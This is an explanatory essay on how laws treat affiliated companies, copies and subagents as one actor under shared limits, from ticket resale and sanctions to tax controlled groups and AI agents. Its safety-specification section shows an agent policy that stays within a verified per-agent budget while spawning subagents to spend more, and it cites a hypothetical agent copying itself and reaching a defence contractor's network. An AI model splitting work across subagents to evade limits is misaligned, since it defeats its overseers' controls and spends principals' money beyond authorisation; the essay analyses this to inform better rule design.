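# When Several Actors Count as One: Affiliates, Copies and Subagents under Shared Limits

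## Why would a rule treat several actors as one?

Many rules set a limit for each actor. A concert promoter lets each buyer have six tickets, election law caps what each committee may give a candidate, and a company allows each of its software agents to spend a fixed sum. Someone who can act through several companies, accounts or helpers has several limits, unless the rule treats them all as one actor. Legislatures and regulators have long worked on this problem, mostly for companies, investors and political committees. It now also arises with artificial intelligence, since one AI system can start many helpers during a single task, and each helper can buy, send or delete things.

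### How a limit multiplies

If a rule allows each actor an amount L, a person who acts through n nominally separate actors can reach n × L without any of them breaking the rule.

In 2025 the FTC, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, sued a Maryland ticket reseller, Key Investment Group, over purchases of this kind. It alleged that the business had used 49 Ticketmaster accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six. At six tickets each, 49 accounts could buy 294, so every account could have stayed within the limit while the business held more than 45 times what one buyer was allowed. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss the case, which means only that the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. His opinion also gives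 the FTC's figures for a Bruce Springsteen concert with a limit of four, where it says 277 accounts were used to buy 1,530 tickets. At four each, those accounts could buy only 1,108, so if the figures are right, some accounts exceeded the limit by themselves.

Splitting a business can also keep it below a legal threshold. A US employer with at least 50 full-time employees (part-timers count in proportion) must offer its full-time staff affordable health coverage or risk a payment to the IRS. Someone who owned two firms with 30 employees each would avoid this requirement if each firm were counted separately. Similarly, if every company got its own tax allowance, an owner could claim more allowances by setting up more companies.

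Suppose a company sets up an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal, and allows it to spend $500 on supplies. The agent starts five subagents and gives each one part of the shopping list. If the limit applies to each agent separately, the six of them can spend 6 × $500 = $3,000. If they share one budget, they can spend $500 in total. The words "each agent may spend $500" do not make clear which the company meant. The gap grows quickly if subagents can start subagents of their own. If each of the five starts five more, the delegation tree (the first agent and every agent started directly or indirectly by it) has 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 members, which can spend $15,500 under separate limits.

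Separate limits cap the damage from any one agent that malfunctions, and they are easy to check because the software needs to track only one agent's spending at a time. But a company that wants to limit its total loss needs a shared budget, and keeping an accurate count while several agents spend at once takes some engineering.

### Adding up and answering for

Aggregation and attribution are easy to confuse. Aggregation means adding up the acts or holdings of several parties and comparing the total with a limit. Attribution means treating one party's act as another's to identify the accountable actor, the person or company to which a rule assigns the act and its consequences.

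According to the IRS, businesses with enough common ownership count as a single employer for the 50-employee test in the American health-coverage rule. Two commonly owned firms with 30 employees each are therefore both subject to the rule, although neither would be on its own. Whether a firm owes a payment, and how much, is still calculated separately for each, so a firm that offers proper coverage does not have to pay because its sister firm fails to offer it.

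A company can be held responsible for what its AI system says even when no shared limit is involved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision in which the airline argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible. The case involved one chatbot and one customer, so the tribunal did not need to add up the conduct of several actors.

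In the purchasing example, the company may have to pay for all $3,000 of goods even though nobody put the six agents under one budget. A shared budget would cap spending at $500 but wouldn't settle who bears the loss if a subagent orders the wrong thing. The two jobs overlap in practice because the same facts matter to both: who started the subagents, who instructed them, and whose money they spent.

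In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' systems, and months later the FBI calls about access to a defence contractor's network. Are the original and its copies one agent or 18? The paper distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each act of an AI to a human principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, from "thick" identification, which tells the AI actors themselves apart as stable units with goals of their own. They think law will need both, because AI agents will make many decisions that no human reviews, and a sanction cannot deter an agent if it lands on a different one.

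Thin identification may be enough for a spending limit. If the rule gives each householder one budget and the software can trace every copy to a householder, all 18 draw on the same sum, and nobody has to decide whether they are one agent or many. But a budget for each principal cannot limit an agent with no known principal, such as the one in the story that no company or user claims.

### Four links between actors

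Most rules that count several parties as one rely on one or more of four links between the parties: ownership, control, agreement and a common decision-maker.

Ownership is the simplest to prove. In an IRS example, one person owns 80 percent or more of two businesses, so the businesses' employees are counted together. Ownership doesn't work as a test where there is nothing to own. Other entities do not usually own government bodies, so the IRS has to let those bodies apply "a good faith reasonable interpretation" of the rule.

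Control, the power to direct another party's decisions, covers more cases. The FEC, which administers US campaign-finance law, treats political committees as affiliated if the same person or group established, financed, maintained or controlled them. Affiliated committees share one contribution limit per candidate, per election, so an organisation that sets up ten committees gets no extra allowance. The federal regulation, *Contribution limitations for affiliated committees and political party committees; transfers* in the eCFR, treats everything the committees give as if it came from a single committee.

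People with no common owner or boss can still act as one by agreement. If six strangers agree to each buy the maximum number of tickets and hand them all to one of the six, they are acting in concert, and a limit that ignores their agreement has failed. The judge in the ticket case made a similar point when he wrote that the harm could come from "individuals who work in concert to recreate what bots otherwise accomplish". But he was explaining why the law covers people who use no automated software, and he did not set a general test for when buyers count as one.

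The FTC's allegations fit the fourth link, a common decision-maker, better. The agency says the reseller used accounts in the names of employees, friends and relatives, and bought hundreds more from people with no connection to it. The reseller chose what every account bought, but the account holders need not have agreed on anything with one another, and the reseller did not control the rest of their lives. This link differs from control, which is power over someone who still makes decisions, because the nominal actors may make none.

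Each of these links can produce two errors. A rule may join independent parties, so that one loses an allowance because a stranger has used it up. Or it may miss connected parties, so that each gets its own allowance. Relix's *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group* reports that the reseller accuses the FTC of the first error. The reseller claims that the agency applies ticket limits to a whole company instead of to each individual, and that on this reading most companies, including nearly all of the Fortune 500, are breaking the law. This objection would be serious if the FTC were suing a firm whose employees had each bought tickets for their own families. It is much weaker when a business allegedly bought tickets through its employees' accounts in order to resell them.

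Rule-makers can choose whether to risk grouping independent actors together or missing real connections. The FEC presumes that a local party committee is affiliated with its state party unless the committee shows that it is independent. Some independent committees will probably be joined to the state party because they never make the case. The opposite presumption would require the regulator to prove every connection, and it would miss more of them. The company with the purchasing agent faces the same choice. If it puts every agent it runs under one $500 budget, an order by the sales department can block an unrelated order by the laboratory.

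### Models, instances, copies and subagents

Applying the four links to AI takes a little vocabulary, because the everyday phrase "an AI" covers several different things.

A model is the product of training. *AI Identity* (2026) describes it as the weights (the numbers set in training), the architecture that processes inputs with them, and a record of the training data. The model stays the same until someone retrains it, and it does nothing until a computer runs it. An instance is one running session of a model, with its own context (the text the model is working from at that moment). The same agent setup may run as thousands of instances at once. Two instances of the same model are copies of each other, whether or not they share a task or any memory.

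Being copies of the same model is a poor reason to count actors as one. Two companies may use copies of the same commercial model that share no owner, instructions or purpose, and a rule that joined all such copies would wrongly combine independent actors on a very large scale. Unlike two human buyers, though, copies have the same weights, which may lead them to the same choice in the same situation without any communication. It is not obvious whether that makes the model a common decision-maker.

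The AI company Anthropic defines agents as language models that use tools in a loop, a definition the programmer Simon Willison highlights. A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format and other software carries out, such as a request to run a search, send an email or place an order. The model reads the result and decides what to do next. The software that executes an order can enforce a spending limit by checking a budget before money leaves the account.

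A subagent is an agent that another agent starts or appoints to do part of its task. In the research system Anthropic describes on its website, a lead agent plans the work and delegates to specialised subagents that run in parallel. Each has its own context and passes a condensed result back to the lead. Arbel and colleagues note that the developer of the model Kimi K2.5 advertises swarms of up to 100 subagents. If each agent could spend $500, a lead agent and 100 subagents could spend $50,500 in total.

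Subagents and copies overlap but are not the same. When a lead agent hands work to a cheaper model from another developer, that model is a subagent but not a copy. A copy of the lead agent running in another customer's session is not its subagent. Tools complicate the distinction further, because a request to an outside service can start a team of agents on someone else's computers.

Even the word "agent" has no single definition. An international standard that *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, which fits a lead agent and each of its helpers. Blycha and colleagues deliberately use a broader definition, which covers an agent that another agent has created, including a copy of itself, and also "a system composed of several AI agents acting together". On that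 definition, the purchasing example contains six agents and a seventh made up of the six. A limit of $500 "per agent" could therefore correctly mean a total of either $3,000 or $500.

### Why a safety specification has to name its actors

A human supervisor would probably notice this ambiguity and ask about it, but a mathematical proof leaves no room for asking, and some researchers want AI safety to rely heavily on proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of high-risk systems supply a quantitative safety guarantee instead of relying on tests alone, since testers can miss faults.

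Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification. The result may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The formal version represents the AI system as a policy π, a function that takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns probabilities for its next action. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns what may happen next, with a set of possible probability distributions where the modellers are unsure. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that score, and the system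 passes if the result falls in the permissible range.

In this scheme, the purchasing agent's specification could be "the agent's purchases never total more than $500". If its policy is to buy nothing itself and start five subagents that spend $500 each, the agent's own purchases total zero, so the verifier can rigorously certify the policy while $2,500 leaves the account. The mathematics is sound, but the specification is too narrow because "the agent's purchases" leaves out what the subagents buy. The policy would fail a specification that covered purchases by the whole delegation tree.

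Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. This seems to help, because what a subagent buys is surely an effect of starting it. But the specification decides which effects are relevant. If it counts only the first agent's purchases, a world model can leave out everyone else's and still meet the requirement.

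One way to avoid deciding which actors count as one is to limit the outcome, for example by requiring that the company's account never fall by more than $500. Using more subagents can't get around that limit. However, it also counts what human staff and unrelated agents spend from the same account, so the purchasing agent may fail, or find its budget gone, because of purchases it had nothing to do with. Unless the company gives the task its own account, the rule wrongly treats independent actors as one because they share an account.

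Dalrymple and colleagues sketch several applications, including a data centre that runs programs for many customers and whose specification includes compliance with legal caps on computing power. If such a cap applies to each customer separately, someone who signs up under two names can use twice the cap, and even a flawless verifier will find that neither account exceeded its limit.

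## When does ownership or control make companies one actor?

A customer who signs up with a data centre under two names is still one person, and proof of identity is enough to show it. Two companies with the same owner are separate legal persons, so a rule that treats them as one has to specify how strong the connection between them must be. Legislators have mostly used either a fixed share of ownership, such as 50 percent, or the power to direct the other company, regardless of shareholding.

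### Funds and their insiders

The US Investment Company Act of 1940 uses both. It governs companies that pool investors' money to buy securities, such as mutual funds, and Congress passed it after a long run of abuses by fund insiders. Sponsors often "dumped" securities on their own funds when nobody else would buy them at the price, according to *Affiliated Transactions*, a 1992 study by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the Act.

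The Act bans sales by "affiliated persons", not only by the sponsor, because the sponsor could otherwise have sold through another company. The U.S. Code defines the term in several ways. Anyone who holds 5 percent or more of a fund's voting securities is affiliated with it, as is any company in which the fund holds 5 percent or more of the voting securities. The fund's officers, directors, employees and investment adviser are affiliates whatever they own. So is anyone who controls the fund, is controlled by it, or is under the same control.

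Control means the power to exercise "a controlling influence" over a company's management or policies, unless that power comes solely from holding an official position there. Outsiders can rarely observe influence directly, so Congress had the law presume that someone has control if they own more than 25 percent of a company's voting securities, directly or through companies they control, and lacks control if they own 25 percent or less. Evidence can rebut either presumption. An investor with 30 percent might show that a rival with 60 percent makes every decision, and the SEC might find that an investor with 20 percent runs a company whose other shareholders never vote. The presumption generally holds until the SEC orders otherwise, so the percentage mainly determines who has to produce the evidence.

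The Act restricts affiliates' dealings with the fund. With a few exceptions, affiliates acting on their own account may not knowingly sell securities or other property to the fund, buy from it or borrow from it. Any loans they make to it must comply with SEC rules. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Transactions of certain affiliated persons and underwriters* extends these bans to affiliates of affiliates.

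Suppose Alder Ltd holds 5 percent of a fund and Birch Ltd holds 5 percent of Alder. Birch's indirect interest in the fund is only 0.25 percent, but it still cannot sell the fund an office building without the SEC's permission. A company that owns 5 percent of Birch may sell freely, unless a closer link such as control ties it to the fund. The Act applies the insider's restrictions to Birch because an insider could otherwise use a company like Birch as a front. It does not add Birch's holdings to anyone else's.

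The SEC must grant an exemption if the terms are fair, nobody is overreaching, and the deal fits the fund's stated policy and the purposes of the Act. The Act also covers insiders who use a front with no formal link to the fund, because a provision reproduced in OpenJurist's *Violation of subchapter* makes it unlawful to do through any other person what the Act forbids one to do oneself.

The 1992 study judged these broad restrictions sound but found that they also blocked harmless deals, and that applying for exemptions was slow and expensive enough to deter funds from good investments. The biggest problem was an SEC rule that requires advance approval when an affiliate joins a fund in a "joint" arrangement, because it was unclear which arrangements were joint. In 1967 the SEC proposed, among other changes, to stop applying this rule to 5 percent shareholders of 5 percent shareholders, which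 would have exempted Birch. It withdrew the proposal two years later, apparently because commenters thought the changes would widen the rule instead of clarifying it. The 1992 staff suggested letting a fund's directors approve joint deals with remote affiliates, while the SEC would continue to review those with close affiliates. Congress had already adopted a similar split in 1980 for business development companies, a more lightly regulated type of fund.

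### The sanctions rule: half or more

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and organisations whose property Americans must freeze, or "block". OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) also treats an entity as blocked if one or more blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the entity itself is not listed. This is the test's only ownership threshold, and it involves no presumption.

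If blocked person X owns 25 percent of a shipping firm and blocked person Y owns another 25 percent, the total is 50 percent and Americans must freeze the firm's property. OFAC adds their stakes because both are blocked, so it doesn't need to prove any agreement between them. X and Y may fall under different sanctions programmes and may never have met. According to White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance*, OFAC informally advised until August 2014 that a firm in this position was not automatically blocked. Two blocked partners could then have held 49 percent each, or 98 percent in total, without the firm being automatically blocked.

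For chains of companies, OFAC's method amounts to a repeated search. It starts with the listed persons, adds every company in which they together own at least half, and repeats with the new companies included until no more qualify. Once a company reaches 50 percent, its own stakes in other companies count in full in the next round. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* stresses that the stakes of a company below 50 percent do not count at all.

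The table gives four examples from OFAC's *Entities Owned by Blocked Persons (50% Rule)*. The third column shows X's proportional interest, calculated by multiplying the shares along each chain and adding the results. OFAC does not use this measure.

| What blocked person X owns | Stake in the last company that counts | X's proportional interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of A; A owns 50% of B | 50% | 25% | B is blocked |
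| 50% of A and 50% of B; A and B each own 25% of C | 50% | 25% | C is blocked |
| 50% of A and 25% of B; A and B each own 25% of C | 25% | 18.75% | C is not blocked |
| 25% of A and 25% of B; A and B each own 50% of C | 0% | 25% | C is not blocked |

X has a 25 percent proportional interest in the last company in three of the four cases, but the rule blocks that company in only two of the three. OFAC checks at each link whether blocked persons own at least half of the company, regardless of how much of the profit would reach X. If X owns half of the first company in a chain of ten, and each company owns half of the next, the tenth is blocked even though X's proportional interest in it is below 0.1 percent.

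Control also does not trigger the rule. Cleary Gottlieb gives the example of a sanctioned person who controls a company but owns only 45 percent of it. The company is not automatically blocked, but OFAC can add it to the list by name and tells Americans to be careful with such firms. OFAC also warns Americans not to sign a contract with an unblocked company if a blocked executive signs for it.

Owners can therefore escape the automatic freeze by selling a few shares. If blocked persons reduce their combined stake to 49 percent in a sale entirely outside US jurisdiction, new dealings with the company are no longer automatically prohibited. However, property that Americans have already frozen stays frozen, and OFAC advises anyone relying on the sale to check that it was not a sham.

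### A rule that came and went

The US government long used a much narrower test for exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and exporters need a licence to send them certain goods. Until September 2025, the restrictions covered a listed company and any related body in the same country that was not "legally distinct" from it. They therefore applied to a branch under another name, but not to a separately incorporated subsidiary unless BIS listed it too.

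The test was simple to apply but also easy to evade. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could set up new firms to receive the goods, and that it had to keep issuing new rules to add those firms to the list. It responded with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025 and borrowed OFAC's 50 percent test. In the bureau's example, one listed company owns 35 percent of an unlisted firm and another owns 15 percent, so the firm is restricted because together they own 50 percent. If that firm owns half of a fourth company, the fourth company is restricted too. If the listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the whole firm, even if they come from the owner with only 15 percent.

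The change moved a lot of work from the government to exporters. Under the old test an exporter could check a customer's name against a list, but the Affiliates Rule also covers companies that aren't listed, so exporters must find out who owns their customers. They are liable for mistakes even if they were not at fault. If an exporter knows that a listed company holds a stake in a customer but cannot tell how large the stake is, the exporter must settle the question, get a licence or find an exception before shipping. BIS later estimated that suspending the rule would save 245 licence applications in a year. That number probably understates the burden, since exporters would have to check the ownership of many more customers to find the ones that need a licence.

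The rule was in force for six weeks before a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, after which it was due to return automatically. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended limits on its exports of rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). In September 2026 the United States and China extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to the same date.

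The Affiliates Rule was still suspended in late November 2026. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that its text is unchanged and that it will return in January unless BIS acts. Lawyers disagree somewhat about what exporters must do in the meantime. Crowell & Moring advises that exporters must still resolve doubts about ownership, although BIS had added that duty to a part of the regulations that the suspension covers.

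None of this is evidence about whether 50 percent is a good threshold. BIS asked the public in 2025 whether it should be lower, but extended the suspension without considering the comments.

### A fixed share or the power to direct?

A fixed percentage is attractive when outsiders have to apply the test. A freight company cannot see how a customer's board makes decisions, and if it faces penalties for an innocent mistake, it needs something it can look up. This still requires good records, and BIS concedes that ownership is opaque in some countries. Owners can also avoid the test by keeping their stake just below the threshold. A listed company that holds 50 percent of a subsidiary can sell one percent to a friendly buyer and still control the subsidiary by keeping the right to appoint its directors.

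An open test of control would cover that arrangement, because the right to appoint directors is a way of directing a company. But it would also leave many honest people unsure whether it applied to them. A supplier with a single large customer may do whatever the customer asks, and it is hard to say when commercial pressure becomes control. The SEC had already complained in 1967 that its staff spent considerable time just helping funds work out whether they needed to apply for approval.

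Fund insiders know their own relationships, so the Investment Company Act can reasonably require them to judge whether they control something. An exporter mostly does not know its customers' relationships, so a control test with no ownership percentage is harsh if the exporter is liable even without fault. This is a good reason for sanctions and export rules to rely on ownership percentages and for insider rules to rely more on control.

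In practice, regulators combine ownership thresholds with control tests. Congress added a 25 percent ownership presumption to a control test. BIS's Affiliates Rule instead starts with a 50 percent threshold that applies automatically. Below that threshold, a significant minority stake or overlapping board membership is a "red flag" that calls for more checks, and BIS can still list a company by name. This combination makes most cases easy to decide and still lets regulators reach an owner who stops at 49 percent. But it works only if the agency has the staff and the will to pursue those owners one by one, which is the work that BIS hoped to reduce.

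### Affiliates in AI law

Laws on AI developers use affiliation for a different purpose, to decide which developers are large enough to regulate. California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), applies to "frontier developers", those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*).

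The distinction matters because only large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing the risks of their models. Duties such as transparency reports and whistleblower protections also apply to smaller frontier developers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Models*.

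Suppose a laboratory has annual revenue of $40 million and its parent company has $2 billion. Under SB 53, the laboratory is a large developer because the affiliate clause includes the parent's revenue. Without that clause, any rich company could avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a subsidiary that sells almost nothing. The law defines affiliates by control, direct or through intermediaries, and gives no percentage. This suits a test that developers apply to themselves, but it leaves room to dispute whether a laboratory's biggest investor is an affiliate if it holds a large minority stake.

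The clause adds up the companies' revenue but not their computing power. If two sister companies each train a separate model with 6 × 10^25 operations, the group has used 1.2 × 10^26 in total, but neither model crosses the threshold. This may be deliberate, since the law addresses what one very capable model could do, and two weaker models do not combine into a stronger one.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 tested whether a developer had spent more than $100 million on the computing used to train frontier models. Amendments in 2026 replaced this with a $500 million revenue test close to California's.

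Both states' size tests depend on a developer's training runs and revenue, not on how many instances of its model are running. These laws use affiliates to identify the responsible company, but they contain no rule for deciding whether that company's agents share a limit.

The ownership percentages also can't be applied directly to subagents, because subagents have no voting securities. The idea of control carries over better, because a lead agent that writes its subagents' instructions and can stop them plainly has power to direct them. But the Investment Company Act presumes that a human being is not under anyone's control. That is sensible for people, but the presumption would need to be reversed for subagents, which exist only to carry out another program's instructions.

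Export rules for AI have begun to consider where a company's ultimate parent is based. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign customers, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. It covers companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A Chinese group therefore cannot avoid the requirement by renting the computers through a subsidiary in Singapore. The same rule restricts chip exports to Singapore and four other countries but exempts some buyers whose ultimate parent is based in the US.

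### When being one actor protects

In antitrust law, companies often argue that they are one actor. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement needs at least two parties. If two companies count as one, they can coordinate prices or strategy without violating Section 1.

The leading case is *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1984. Copperweld owned all of Regal Tube, a maker of steel tubing. When a former Regal executive started a competing business, Copperweld sent letters warning firms that might deal with him, and a supplier withdrew from a contract to provide his tube mill. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under Section 1 of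 the Sherman Act because they have the same interests. A company's coordination with its own internal division is not a conspiracy under Section 1, and the Court saw no reason to change that answer when the division is incorporated as a subsidiary.

A corporate group that uses its size unlawfully can still be liable under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation even by a single firm. The Court did not decide whether the protection for parents and subsidiaries applies when the parent owns only part of the subsidiary.

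In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010) the Court refused to extend the protection to a joint business of separate owners. The league's 32 teams licensed their logos through a jointly run company, National Football League Properties, which gave Reebok an exclusive licence to make team headwear. American Needle, a cap maker that lost its own licence, sued. The league argued that the teams acted as one when they licensed their logos. The justices unanimously disagreed, because the teams were independently owned businesses that could compete with each other to license their logos. They asked whether the arrangement joined "independent centers of decisionmaking" and gave little weight to the fact that the teams acted through a single company. The ruling left a court to decide whether the agreement unreasonably restrained competition.

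*American Needle* looks past corporate form to find several actors behind one company, while OFAC's sanctions rule looks past it to find one blocked owner behind several companies. Antitrust and sanctions law can also treat the same pair of firms differently. A parent that owns 60 percent of a subsidiary can be certain that sanctions against the parent would also freeze the subsidiary's property, but not that a court would treat the two as incapable of conspiring.

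## How does tax law make a group of companies share one allowance?

Sanctions and export rules extend a restriction from an owner to the companies it owns. US tax law works more like a shared budget, making related companies divide one allowance. Congress wrote these rules after business owners found they could get another tax break by forming another company.

### One business, ten exemptions

For much of the twentieth century, the federal corporate tax consisted of a normal tax on all of a company's profit and a surtax on profit above an exempt amount, which was $25,000 until 1975. The exemption was one of several provisions for small businesses, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Vogel Fertilizer Co* (1982), but large organisations could claim it many times by splitting themselves into small companies.

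In the early 1960s the surtax was 22 percent, so a full $25,000 exemption saved a company $5,500 a year. A business that earned $250,000 in one company paid surtax on $225,000, which came to $49,500. If the owner divided it into ten companies earning $25,000 each, none of them paid surtax, and each of the nine extra companies saved $5,500 a year.

Before 1964 the IRS could challenge this only by arguing about motive. Under *26 USC 1551*, for example, if owners move property into a new or dormant company, the IRS can refuse that company the exemption unless the taxpayer shows that getting it was not a major purpose of the move. Owners often had another reason to offer, since someone with ten shops may well want to protect the other nine from one shop's debts.

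The Revenue Act of 1964 replaced most of this argument with a percentage test. It added sections 1561 to 1563 to the tax code, which defined a "controlled group" of companies by how much of their stock the same owners held and gave the group one exemption. But a group could still claim an exemption for every member if it paid a 6 percent penalty tax on the first $25,000 of each member's profit. The Act also raised the surtax to 26 percent starting in 1965, which made each exemption worth $6,500. The ten companies could therefore pay $15,000 in penalty tax to save $58,500.

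Many owners could also stay outside the definition. Companies that shared an owner, rather than owning one another, formed a "brother-sister" group only if one person held at least 80 percent of each. So two partners who each owned half of ten companies had no controlled group and kept all ten exemptions without penalty.

Congress dealt with both problems in the Tax Reform Act of 1969. It phased out the penalty option, which limited each group to one exemption for tax years beginning after 1974. It also widened the brother-sister definition from one owner to as many as five.

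### The fertiliser company and the popcorn company

The 1969 version widened the definition and made it more complicated. Five or fewer people, estates or trusts had to own at least 80 percent of each company, by votes or by value. They also had to own more than 50 percent of each company when each person's stake counted only as far as it was identical in all of them. This identical ownership is the sum of each person's smallest stake in any of the companies. Someone who owns 60 percent of one company and 20 percent of the other contributes 20 percent.

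Arthur Vogel owned 77.49 percent of Vogel Fertilizer, an Iowa company, and Richard Crain, an unrelated shareholder, owned the other 22.51 percent. Vogel also held 87.5 percent of the votes in Vogel Popcorn and more than 90 percent of its value. Crain had no shares in the popcorn business. Vogel's identical ownership across the two companies was 77.49 percent, which passed the 50 percent test, but his stake in the fertiliser company was 2.51 points short of 80 percent. Whether the two companies had to share an exemption depended on whether Crain's shares counted towards the 80 percent.

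A Treasury regulation let the five or fewer owners reach 80 percent "singly or in combination", so a person with shares in only one of the companies could count toward the 80 percent there. Vogel Fertilizer at first paid its taxes on this basis. In 1976 the Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the IRS, rejected the regulation in another company's case, and Vogel Fertilizer asked for a refund. Federal appeals courts disagreed about the regulation. The Supreme Court settled the matter in January 1982, ruling for Vogel Fertilizer by seven votes to two.

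The two sides disagreed about what the 80 percent test was for. The IRS accepted that, on its reading, the test did not measure the connection between the companies. It only ensured that each company had few owners, so that a majority owner who needed extra votes would not have to persuade many shareholders. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that having few owners does not make two companies related. He relied on the Treasury's own explanation to Congress in 1969, which described the same five or fewer people owning 80 percent of each company. The Treasury had presented the 50 percent test as an added safeguard, to limit the wider definition to companies that their owners controlled as a single enterprise.

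Brennan also worried that the regulation could take shareholders by surprise. Crain's company could lose part of its allowance to a popcorn business that he had no stake in and might know nothing about. If only people who own shares in both companies count, each of them at least knows that both companies exist.

The IRS objected that the Court's reading made a single share decisive. If Crain had bought one share of Vogel Popcorn, the two companies would have become a group. Brennan answered that any mechanical test has a sharp cutoff, and that nobody would buy a share to create a group, because being in a group costs money. That is true, but an owner who wants to avoid a group can use the same cutoff just by keeping each partner from owning shares in the other companies.

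In dissent, Justice Blackmun thought that both the wording and the history were ambiguous. He argued that the 50 percent test already measured the overlap between companies, so the 80 percent test could serve a different purpose, and that the IRS was entitled to choose between reasonable readings.

In an example from a footnote to the opinion, one person owns between 51 and 55 percent of each of five companies. A second investor owns the rest of two of the companies, and three other investors each own the rest of one. The Treasury would have given the five companies one exemption to share. On the Court's reading, only the two companies with the same second investor form a group, so the five have four exemptions. A majority owner could therefore keep companies from forming a group by taking a different partner, with more than 20 percent, in each.

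Congress removed this possibility in 2004, at least for the shared tax allowance, by dropping the 80 percent test. The remaining test requires more than 50 percent identical ownership, which Vogel's two companies would meet. The Internal Revenue Code's *Definitions and special rules* keeps both tests for other laws that borrow the definition, unless those laws provide otherwise. Two companies can therefore share one tax allowance but count as separate under another law.

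### Who is in the group today

The table shows two companies with four unrelated owners.

| Owner | Share of the bakery | Share of the café | Identical ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| Ben | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Carla | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Dev | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 55% |

Identical ownership is 55 percent, so the companies are a brother-sister group under section 1561 and share its allowance. To be treated as one employer for pensions, they must also pass the 80 percent test. Only Ana and Ben count toward it, because only they own shares in both companies. Together they own 70 percent of the bakery and 75 percent of the café, so the companies fail the test and pension law treats them as separate employers. They would have passed under the old Treasury regulation, since the four owners together hold all of both companies.

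Now suppose that Carla and Dev are married. The code's constructive ownership rules treat a person as owning shares that someone else holds. Carla counts as the owner of her husband's 25 percent of the café unless all four of these conditions hold. She must own none of it directly. She must not be a director or an employee or take part in its management. The café must get no more than half of its income from sources such as rent and dividends. Dev must be free to sell his shares without restrictions that favour her or their children under 21.

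If Carla works at the café on Saturdays, she fails these conditions. She then counts as owning 30 percent of the bakery and 25 percent of the café, which raises identical ownership to 80 percent. The law now treats her, Ana and Ben as owning all of both companies, and the two businesses become one group for pensions as well. It is odd that a Saturday job decides this, but Congress needed a checkable sign that a couple runs its businesses together.

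Similar rules cover other indirect holdings. Someone with an option to buy shares counts as owning them, so an owner gains nothing by transferring stock to a friend and keeping the right to buy it back. Partners, trust beneficiaries and shareholders with an interest of 5 percent or more count as owning a proportionate part of the shares that the partnership, trust or company holds. Parents and their children under 21 count as owning each other's shares. A person counts as owning the shares of grandparents, grandchildren and adult children only if that person already owns more than 50 percent of the company. Shares are attributed through only one family link, so shares that a woman counts as owning through her husband are not also attributed to her father.

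The test is simpler for parent-subsidiary groups, in which one company owns others. The common parent must own at least 80 percent of one subsidiary, by votes or value, and members of the group must together own at least 80 percent of every other company in it. If a parent owns 80 percent of S, and S owns 80 percent of T, all three are in the group, even though the parent's proportional interest in T is only 64 percent. T is also in the group if the parent owns 30 percent of it and S owns 50 percent. A group can include some companies owned by a person and others owned by a company, as when Ana personally owns two companies and one of them owns a third.

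A parent could try to keep its stake below 80 percent by giving shares to people who will not oppose it. Section 1563 counters this by excluding certain shares from the calculation. If a parent owns 70 percent of a company and a pension trust for the company's employees owns the other 30, the trust's shares are excluded and the parent counts as owning all the rest. The section also excludes shares that an employee may not freely sell and shares held by a charity that the parent controls. These exclusions apply only where they help to create a group, so an owner cannot use them to break one up.

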